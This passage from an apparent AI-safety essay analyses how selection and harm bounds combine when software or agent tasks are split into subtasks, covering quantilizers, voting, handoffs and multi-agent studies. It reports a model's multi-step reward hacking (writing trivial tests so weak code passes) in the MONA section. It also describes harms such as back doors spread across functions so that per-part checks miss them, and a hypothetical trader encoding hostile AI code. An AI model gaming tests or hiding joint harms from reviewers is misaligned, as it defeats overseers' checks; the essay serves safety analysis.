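Splitting a task helps less when some parts are much harder than others. In the program where one function is right one time in 1,000 and the other three 46% of the time, drawing each function until it passes can make a harmful version of the hard one up to 1,000 times as likely. If all four functions are equally likely to be harmful in the base model, the upper bound on the chance of harm is about 1 in 4,000, which is over the limit. The bound is 1 in 1,000 if all the harm lies in the hard function, and about 1 in 460,000 if it all lies in the easy ones. A developer who wants splitting to save budget should therefore try to break up the hardest part, especially if that part could also do damage.

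### When one step changes the risk of the next

So far we have assumed that the base model writes each function independently. In practice it usually sees the earlier functions when it writes the next one, and selection can then put it in a riskier situation.

Suppose the first function builds database queries and the second uses them. Nine times in ten, the base model builds the queries with a library that guards against malicious input, and then the second function is never harmful. One time in ten, it builds them by pasting text together. This does no harm in itself, but the second function then opens a security hole one time in 100,000. On average, the second function is harmful one time in a million.

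Suppose the first function is tested for speed and only the pasted version passes. After this selection, the base model always writes the second function in the risky situation, where its harm rate is 1 in 100,000. Selecting the second function can raise that rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. A developer who multiplied the average rate of 1 in 1,000,000 by ten, for the second selection alone, would have expected at most 1 in 100,000. The true bound is 10 × 10 times the average rate, because both selections count even though the hole lies entirely within the second function. With four functions, the first three selections could each make the risky situation ten times as common, so the rate of harm in the last function could rise by the full factor of 10,000.

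The sum bound therefore requires the base model's expected harm at the next step to be at most hᵢ, either after every history that selection can produce or on average over those histories, weighted by how often selection produces them. A low average over the base model's own histories isn't enough, because selection may favour the few dangerous ones.

To measure each function's rate of harm after selected histories, the developer can select the earlier functions as usual, then draw the next one without selection and review it. With a factor of ten for each of the four functions, the bound stays within 1 in 10,000 if each of these rates is at most 1 in 400,000. By the 3/h rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1.2 million draws of each function, all harmless. The result covers only harms that a reviewer can recognise in a single function.

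### Quantilizers in repeated decisions

Jessica Taylor's early work on quantilizers includes an example in which it is easy to calculate the difference between treating two games as one decision and treating them as two. In each game, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution makes every number equally likely. With q = 1/8, the agent can quantilize each game separately, picking at random from 0.875 to 1 both times, or quantilize the pair, picking at random among all pairs that total at least 1.5.

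| Method | Average total earned | Chance that both numbers are at least 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1.00 | 1 in 64 |
| Quantilizing the pair | 1.67 | 1 in 8 |
| Quantilizing each game separately | 1.875 | Certain |

If all the damage comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875, quantilizing the pair multiplies expected damage by 8, while quantilizing the games separately multiplies it by 64. This helps explain MIRI's warning about repeated games. Quantilizing the games separately earns more, but not because it is a better method. An agent that quantilized the pair with q = 1/64 would run the same 64-fold risk and earn slightly more still, 1.88 on average.

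If the damage is a sum of one part for each game, quantilizing the games separately multiplies the damage by at most 8. Taylor calls this an additive cost constraint and warns that assuming it may be dangerous. She imagines an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, where the base distribution makes both equally likely. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. If the trades spelled out the code of a hostile AI, the result could be catastrophic. Yet no single trade would be more than twice as likely as in the base distribution, so under the additive assumption this trader would do at most twice as much damage as one that trades at random.

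Taylor doesn't expect a quantilizer to behave like this if it treats each trade separately, and she suspects that separate quantilization is usually safe. But her example shows that small factors on single decisions don't establish safety unless the costs are additive. She leaves open whether a weaker assumption could allow separate quantilization while ruling out the trader.

Carey avoided the problem in his simulated tasks by selecting whole policies, or complete rules for choosing the agent's actions. His quantilizers learned from the recorded human games with the highest total scores. The bound then covers everything the agent does in a game, but selection again requires a lot of data. He had 380 recorded games of video pinball, so the top 1% is about four games.

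### Counting visits to states

Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) gives a way to quantilize over many steps that accounts for how one step affects the next. It uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated decisions. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent earns a known reward in each state.

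Kosoy adds an unknown penalty and assumes that it also belongs to single states. A history's total cost is then a weighted sum of the penalties for the states along the way, with later ones usually counting for less. Under this assumption, it doesn't matter how much more likely a whole history becomes. What matters is how much more time the agent spends in each state than a trusted reference policy does. The best policy maximises

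average reward - η × (largest ratio of time in a state to the reference policy's time there),

where η sets how heavily potential harm counts against reward. The ratio is an amplification factor for visits to states.

In the database query example, the reference policy reaches the state "the second function has a security hole" one time in a million, and selection can raise that to one in 10,000. The ratio is 100, so Kosoy's measure includes the effect of the first selection, which the developer's step-by-step sum left out.

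Kosoy also proves that an algorithm can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. With the usual geometric discounting, where each time step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, this policy can depend only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random.

The assumption about penalties excludes joint harm unless the states record enough of the past. For Taylor's trader, a state that holds only the latest trade would not capture the danger. The state would have to include the whole recorded file, and there could be up to 2^1,000,000 possible files by the end. The ratio for the dangerous file is then the product of a million factors of 2. Even an efficient algorithm is useless with that many states. Kosoy's method therefore works best when a short description of the present includes everything about the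 past that could affect harm.

### Likely actions and unlikely plans

A planner could also stay within a budget for the whole plan while choosing one action at a time. Jeremy Gillen proposes this in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a 2023 post about limiting how hard an agent pursues its goals. The planner starts from the distribution over complete plans that it would ideally use, such as a quantilizer's. It draws the first action according to its probability in this distribution, then the second given the first, and so on. Gillen writes that this will look like quantilizing each action separately if the actions contribute to harm independently, and like quantilizing them together if they don't.

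Suppose the ideal distribution for the four-function program is a 0.01-quantilizer over whole programs, ranked by how many functions are right. The top 1% then contains every program with three or four right functions and some of those with two. In a draw from this top 1%, the first function is right 59.5% of the time. A planner that follows Gillen's method would pick a wrong first function about 40% of the time, even though it could have used its test to find a right one. If it draws the other functions in the same way, no program becomes more than 100 times as likely, and 1% of the programs it produces are completely correct, which is the most possible under that limit.

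To get these probabilities right, the planner has to know what share of each first function's possible continuations would end up in the top 1%. Here the share is 5.95% if the first function is right and 0.45% if it is wrong. In a real project, nobody knows such figures without exploring the continuations, which splitting the task was meant to avoid.

In the discussion of the post, Charlie Steiner raised the classic difficulty with quantilizers that a plan can be very unlikely as a whole even if every action in it is likely. He agreed that an exact factorization of the distribution over plans would avoid this, but suspected that exact factorizations are rare. Gillen conceded that the final distribution might be hard to factorize, but expected the base distribution to be easier to factorize approximately. He hoped to prove that some approximations leave q unchanged or nearly unchanged, but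 had not yet worked on this.

Approximation errors can multiply across subtasks, just as selection does. If a planner makes each of four functions up to 10% too likely, the whole program may be up to 46% too likely, which is about half a bit. Over a million steps, an excess of one part in 100,000 per step could make the whole plan about 22,000 times as likely as it should be, or 14.4 bits. Gillen's fallback is to correct the approximate plans by rejection sampling, which discards some plans so that the rest occur in the right proportions. This works in principle because the planner can calculate how likely each finished plan should be. But the worse the approximation, the more plans the planner has to discard, so the correction may use up the draws that splitting saved.

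### Does separate selection favour joint harm?

The product bound for joint harm is a worst case because it assumes that every piece of the harmful combination passes its test. How likely that is depends partly on whether pieces score higher when they fit together.

The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking in reinforcement learning as an undesired strategy that earns a high reward through two or more steps, all of which are necessary. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The researchers rewarded the test cases for being correct but not for being thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code could pass. The model earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better tests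 that the researchers had held back.

MONA trains each step on its own reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, not on what later steps actually achieve. Writing easy tests then brought the model no extra reward, and it stopped writing them. It earned less reward during training than the ordinary model, but its code did much better on the held-back tests. The multi-step hacking could return when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes.

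The same reasoning applies to selection. If the developer chooses the first function by how well finished programs score, pieces that together exploit the score have an advantage. If the developer chooses it by its own test, a piece of a back door has no advantage over any other correct version, but it still passes. Separate tests therefore remove the advantage without reducing the bound of 1 in 100. Farquhar and colleagues likewise stress that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee anything about what the model does. A model might still pursue a multi-step hack that its training never rewarded.

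### How to show that harms are local

Software engineers can turn some joint harms into local ones with Hoare logic, which *FM-Agent* (2026) applies to large systems with the help of language models. Each function has a contract, made up of a pre-condition that must be true before the function runs and a post-condition that will then be true when it finishes. For example, if x is greater than 0, a function that sets y to x + 1 guarantees that y is greater than 1. The code that calls the function must establish the pre-condition and can rely on the post-condition. If every function meets its contract, the separate proofs combine into a guarantee for the whole program.

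Contracts matter for the budget because the program can do something that the combined guarantee rules out only if at least one function breaks its contract. The harm then depends on a failure inside a single function, so the sum bound applies. In the earlier example, a contract would state whether A or B has to check the input. Deleting the check from that function would break its contract, and a reviewer could see this without reading the other function.

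Contracts also help when one step affects the next. A function has to meet its contract on every input that satisfies the pre-condition, so a proof that it does covers both typical situations and the unusual ones that selection makes common. But like any other specification, a contract can omit harms, and *FM-Agent* notes that writing formal specifications for every function in a large system takes expertise and a lot of manual work.

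Language models can write informal contracts instead. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) tests a system in which a model summarises each function in ordinary language and uses the summaries to look for memory errors. In early results on one set of test programs, this approach had mixed effects on how many of the 897 faulty programs were missed.

| Model | Missed without summaries | Missed with summaries |
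|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 | 25 |

The paper warns that if a summary leaves out a condition, reasoning from one function to the next can amplify the mistake. The omission could also hide a joint harm, so informal contracts are weak evidence that a task's harms are local.

A developer can also limit how subtasks affect one another, for example by running each function in its own sandbox and allowing only a few kinds of data to pass between them. Fewer connections leave fewer ways for harmless parts to combine into something harmful. But listing the connections inside a system can't rule out danger from outside it. Taylor's trader had only two possible actions per minute, and the danger came from an outside computer that nobody had considered.

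### Checking the assembled result

If the developer can't show that each harm is confined to one function, they can examine the finished program. Checking each function separately can't replace this, because each piece of a harm spread over several functions may look harmless on its own. Such a check might miss 100% of back doors that need all four functions.

If all the harm is spread over several subtasks, the final check must miss no more than 1 harmful program in 100. That is the same requirement as when the developer selects whole programs, so splitting the task hasn't loosened it.

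If most harms are local, a much weaker check is enough. Suppose 5% of the base model's harmful programs need all four functions to cause harm and the rest need only one. Without a final check, the bound is about 1 in 2,000. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the check only has to catch 82% of the joint harms. The developer needs some evidence for the 5% figure, though. A set of known harmful programs may overstate the share of local harms, because reviewers find those more easily.

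When the check rejects a program, the developer can draw four new functions and try again. This adds little selection if rejections are rare, but up to one bit if half of the assembled programs fail.

### The million moves again

The difference between sums and products explains the puzzle of MAKER's 3,330 bits. If harm could come only from single, typical moves in the Towers of Hanoi, voting could raise it by at most 0.22% over the whole run, because voting raises the probability of any answer on such a move by at most 0.22%. On a move that the model gets right only half the time, voting can at most double the probability of an answer, so it could at most double the harm from that move.

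Voting should in fact make harm from single moves much rarer. Suppose that on every move, one reply in a million is harmful and nearly all the others are right. Without voting, a run of 1,048,575 moves would contain at least one harmful move 65% of the time. With voting, a harmful answer has to get three votes ahead of the right one, which happens about once in 10^18 decisions if the votes are independent. The chance of any harmful move in the run falls to about one in a trillion. (Correlated mistakes would weaken this protection.)

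The design of Meyerson and colleagues' system also limits how one step can change the risk of the next. As long as the run is correct, the solution determines the move and position that each agent receives, so an earlier agent cannot steer a later one into an unusual situation or leave it a message.

Joint harm would have to come from the complete sequence of moves. The shortest solution is unique, and anyone can work it out beforehand and see that it is harmless, so the huge amplification factor is no cause for concern. The finished sequence is an extreme case of what Steiner described, a plan that is unlikely as a whole even though each action in it is likely.

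Taylor's trader also makes about a million small decisions, but nobody knows beforehand what the complete sequence will do. A large software project is similar in this respect. If agents decided how to split such a project, as they did in the multiplication experiment, a developer could not compare the result with a known solution. The developer would need contracts that cover how the parts fit together, or a final check on the result.

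## What happens when subtasks depend on one another?

In the example so far, any four correct functions combine into a correct program. The chance of a correct program is the product of the four success rates, so selecting the functions separately takes a total of 13.3 bits, the same as selecting whole programs. In most real projects the parts depend on one another, and the total can be higher or lower.

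### Specifications that are too narrow

Suppose the four functions exchange dates. The program works with any of four date formats, as long as all the functions use the same one. When the base model writes a whole program, it picks a format at random and uses it throughout, and the program is still correct one time in 10,000.

A developer who splits the task might choose one format in advance, so that each function's test can check for it. The first function now passes only one time in 40, because it has to be correct and use the chosen format. The model can then copy the format from the first function, so the other three still each pass one time in ten. All four pass one time in 40,000, and selection takes 15.3 bits instead of 13.3. The bound on harm rises from 1% to 4%, and the developer gains nothing, since programs in the other formats were just as good.

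In general, if the specifications accept only a fraction f of the successful outputs, splitting takes log2(1/f) extra bits. This is the same waste that false rejects cause, and it adds up across subtasks. If each test always rejects the same 10% of right versions, the waste is 0.15 bits per part, which comes to 0.6 bits for four functions and 15 bits for 100. (The puzzle that MAKER solved has only one shortest solution, so specifying every move ruled out nothing.)

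If the developer names the format in the prompt, each function is again right one time in ten, which takes fewer draws. The total selection is unchanged, because the prompt makes programs in that format four times as common, which is itself two bits of selection. The developer can avoid this extra selection by accepting any format for the first function and requiring the others to match it, but the model then has to write the first function before the others.

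### Choosing among plans

A developer can also have the model propose m plans for splitting the task and keep the best one. As with best-of-n, this makes any plan at most m times as likely, so it adds at most log2(m) bits of selection.

The bits used to choose a plan aren't wasted if the plans differ in quality. Suppose one plan in eight leads to a correct program one time in 1,250, and the other seven never do. The model still succeeds one time in 10,000. Picking the good plan uses 3 bits and finding a correct program under it uses 10.3, so the total is 13.3 bits, as before. If all eight plans are equally good, choosing among them can waste 3 bits and bring the total to 16.3.

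Sampling extra plans does not reliably improve results. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tests agents that write a plan and then choose actions on websites. On one benchmark, success rose from 38.8% with one plan and one candidate action to 43.2% with two plans and four candidate actions for each. Using four plans doubled the number of samples, but success was 43.0%. On another benchmark, success fell from 83.3% with one plan and one action to 80.6% with two plans and four actions for each.

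### A shorter context changes the base model

Splitting a task can also take fewer bits than doing it whole, because a model may work better when its context (the text it reads before answering) contains only what one subtask needs. If this raised the success rate on each function from 10% to 20%, the program would be right one time in 625 and need 9.3 bits instead of 13.3.

This saving comes from the change in context rather than from the arithmetic of splitting. A model that reads a different context gives different outputs, so the developer has in effect switched to a better base model. Near-certain success still takes 13.3 bits when counted from the original whole-program distribution. To count from the new distribution, the developer has to measure its harm rate, which may be higher if, for example, the shorter context leaves out a warning about handling passwords.

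One reason a fresh context can help is that models make more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, who found that accuracy per step fell over a long task, partly for this reason. Having the model reason before it answered reduced the effect, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*

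A shorter context is not always better, though. Liu and colleagues gave models pairs of mathematics problems to solve one after the other. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt left out the first, 57.2% when it included the first answer, and 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. The increase from 36.2% to 57.2% is about 0.7 bits. But the two problems were unrelated and the prompts gave different instructions, so the wording may explain much of the difference.

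### What handoffs cost

When a new agent takes over with a fresh context, the previous agent has to pass on what the new one needs to know. Anchan and Sen call the accuracy lost to a long context the "attention tax" and the accuracy lost when information is passed between agents the "handoff tax". They measure both in nats, as reductions in the logarithm of the success rate, so that losses from separate steps can be added together.

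Suppose each step adds k tokens to the context, and each token in the context costs λ nats at every step. A handoff note is s tokens long, and each handoff costs h nats. At step t, a single agent carries k(t-1) - s tokens more than a fresh agent that starts from a note. Over L steps, this costs the single agent an extra (L-1)(λkL/2 - λs) nats, while handing off after every step costs (L-1)h. Splitting therefore wins when

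L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

With the illustrative values k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, splitting is better for tasks of 22 steps or more. For long tasks, giving each agent about √(2h/(λk)) steps, or four to five here, is better still because it requires fewer handoffs. If a long context does no damage, λ is zero and splitting is never better.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on a bookkeeping task in which gpt-oss-20b kept a running balance through a list of transactions. A single agent worked through the whole list in one conversation. In the split system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a handoff note for the next. Some entries reversed an earlier transaction and gave only its number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with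 over 36,000.

| Transactions | Final balance right, single agent | Final balance right, split | Bits needed, single agent | Bits needed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0 of 100 runs | 10% | probably over 5 | 3.3 |

Anchan and Sen predicted that splitting would start to win at about 10 transactions, using only the context curve and the handoff tax. They measured both without using the split system's results, but settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. The prediction correctly gave the winner at all three lengths tested, although none of them was close to 10. The handoff tax was about 0.036 nats per handoff, which would add up to about one bit over the 19 handoffs in a list of 100 transactions. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true tax could be zero. MAKER avoided the tax by passing on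 the complete position of the disks.

Whether a long context does harm also depends on what counts as a failure. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen added up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. If another program has to read that line, splitting the task might help. Repeating the instruction next to the problem might work just as well and would need no handoff.

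### When an intermediate result is safe to keep

Splitting saves work because the developer can keep each good result and retry only what failed. If a task has 100 steps and each is right 90% of the time, a complete run is right about one time in 38,000. A 95% chance of at least one correct run would then take about 113,000 runs, or 11 million steps. With a perfect check after every step, retrying only the failed steps would take about 111 steps on average.

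Liu and colleagues work out what happens when the check makes mistakes. In their procedure, the model attempts a step until a result passes the check, then builds on that result. If R attempts in a row fail the check, the whole run stops. Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects an attempt and α the chance that an accepted result is wrong. If these rates hold whenever the work so far is correct, all N steps come out right with probability at least

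((1 - ρ^R)(1 - α))^N.

More attempts bring ρ^R closer to zero but, as with resampling whole programs, don't change α, the share of accepted results that are wrong. Enough attempts can bring the probability of success over N steps to S only if α is below 1 - S^(1/N). For S = 95%, that limit is about 1.3% with four steps, 0.05% with 100 steps and 5 in 100 million with a million steps.

These limits are hard to meet even for the four-function program. The original model gets a function right one time in ten, so a 95% chance of a correct program requires tests that pass no more than about 1 wrong function in 700. If the tests pass 1 wrong function in 100, about 8% of the accepted functions are wrong and the program is correct 71% of the time. This takes 12.8 bits of selection, exactly the floor for a 71% success rate.

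A function can also pass a good test and still cause problems later. Suppose half of the first functions that pass are too slow once the fourth function calls them thousands of times. Only half of the programs that pass all four tests are then correct. The developer has to discard the slow programs and select the first function again, which brings the total to 14.3 bits.

Liu and colleagues point out that the check has to cover everything the developer passes on. Checking the final answer does not test the reasoning kept with it, and a correct answer may leave out an assumption that the next step needs.

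The bookkeeping test shows how a wrong result can spoil later work even when every agent has a short context. Some transactions were fees, calculated as a percentage of the current balance. In the split system, the error rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth. Almost all of these later errors came from wrong balances in earlier steps. After the fiftieth transaction, 3 of 55 fees were wrong when the previous balance was right, compared with 283 of 340 when it was wrong.

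The limit on attempts helps contain this kind of damage, because a wrong result may leave the model in a position where nothing passes the next check. In Liu and colleagues' example, a task has 100 steps and allows 12 attempts at each, the check rejects half of all attempts, and 1 accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. The task then succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. The rejection and error rates are hypothetical. The team's experiments did not test the formulas, because they kept several candidates at once and continued even when none passed.

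### Mistakes that agents share or pass on

Voting can correct a mistake only if most of the votes avoid it. Anchan and Sen consider samples that are each wrong with probability ε. With probability c, all the samples share a single outcome, and otherwise they are independent. The result of the vote is wrong with probability at least cε, however many samples vote.

With ε = 5.5% and c = 0.12, the vote is wrong at least 0.66% of the time, and a task with 100 such steps succeeds at most 52% of the time. Other patterns of shared mistakes with the same correlation could make the vote wrong about 3% of the time, which would cut the success rate over 100 steps to about 4%. Measuring how often pairs of answers agree is therefore not enough to show that voting will work.

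Agents that do different subtasks can also pass mistakes on. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, studied this with value-added tax on 40 invented sales, some across borders. Each case required five decisions, including which country's tax applied and whether the customer, rather than the seller, had to account for it. Santos kept the model, tools and checks the same, and divided the decisions among one, two, three or five workers under a simple coordinating program. He ran each case five times, and also tested a single agent without the coordinator.

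In a second test, he replaced one decision in each case with a false record that had the correct format and cited a plausible rule.

| Design | Right answers | Right answers with one false record |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinator | 75.5% | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 31.0% |

Two or three workers did best in the normal test, but their lead over five workers did not meet the standard Santos had set in advance. When he gave the single agent a longer prompt, so that it used nearly as many tokens as the two workers, it reached 76.5%. The remaining gap between the single agent and the two workers could be due to chance.

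Splitting the task more finely mostly changed where mistakes happened rather than preventing them. The single agent failed 49 times, and 30 of those failures began with the wrong country. With five workers, 39 of 46 failures began in the last decision, where one worker had to combine records that others had written.

The false record did more damage when several workers shared the task, because later workers treated it as an established fact. The coordinated systems replaced it in about 78% of runs, but often with another wrong record, or after other workers had already used it. (The single agent's result is not directly comparable, because Santos inserted the false record after that agent had finished its work.)

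Automatic retries can also hide selection. When Santos made a worker time out, the one-worker design's score rose from 72% to 88%. The design used nearly three times as many tokens. In effect, it made about two extra attempts at the whole case and kept one that passed the checks. Choosing among three attempts can use up to 1.6 bits of selection, and a developer who counts only deliberate sampling would miss them.

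### Which tasks gain from splitting

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of single agents with groups of agents. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, with one single-agent design and four multi-agent designs, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same.

Performance fell most on PlanCraft, a benchmark about crafting items in the game Minecraft. A single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time on average, while the four multi-agent designs succeeded between 17.0% and 34.6% of the time, a relative drop of 39% to 70%. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. In a multi-agent group, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the third could have done everything itself. Messages between the agents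 used up much of the budget.

*Plancraft* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, describes tasks in which one agent acts at a time, every action has a predictable result, and the agent can see its whole inventory. Other agents therefore have little to find out. The worst-performing design also joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, so part of its drop in performance may come from combining them poorly.

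Financial analysis gave the opposite result. Agents could look into company filings, news and other sources in parallel, and a design with a central coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%.

The selection floor is log2(S/p), so the change in bits depends only on the ratio of the two success rates. A negative figure below means splitting reduced the selection needed.

| Task | Single agent | Split among agents | Change in bits needed |
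|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, 50 transactions (Anchan and Sen) | 4% | 18% | -2.2 |
| Financial analysis (Kim and colleagues) | 34.9% | 63.1% | -0.9 |
| Web research, best design (Kim and colleagues) | 31.8% | 34.7% | -0.1 |
| Minecraft crafting (Kim and colleagues) | 56.8% | 17.0% to 34.6% | +0.7 to +1.7 |

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. On real software bugs, where most single agents were above that level, all four multi-agent designs did slightly worse than single agents. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the threshold is a rough guide.

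Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, offer a more direct way to find where to split a task. They draw each step as a point and connect it to the later steps that depend on it. If removing one connection would divide the drawing in two, a different agent can do each part, and the first only has to pass the second the result that links them. When many connections run between the parts, the second agent needs most of the first one's context anyway.

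Their experiments are broadly consistent with this. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent completed 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, where each command tends to depend on the results of earlier ones. Three general-purpose methods for splitting tasks completed between 67.5% and 71.5%. On research reports, which consist of fairly separate questions, two of the three methods beat the single agent.

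Yuan and colleagues' own method starts a new agent only where it predicts a single connection. On everyday tasks it raised the score from 53.6 to 71.8, and on research reports from 51.5 to 55.2. On the command-line tasks it avoided most of the loss but still scored slightly below the single agent, at 75.5%.
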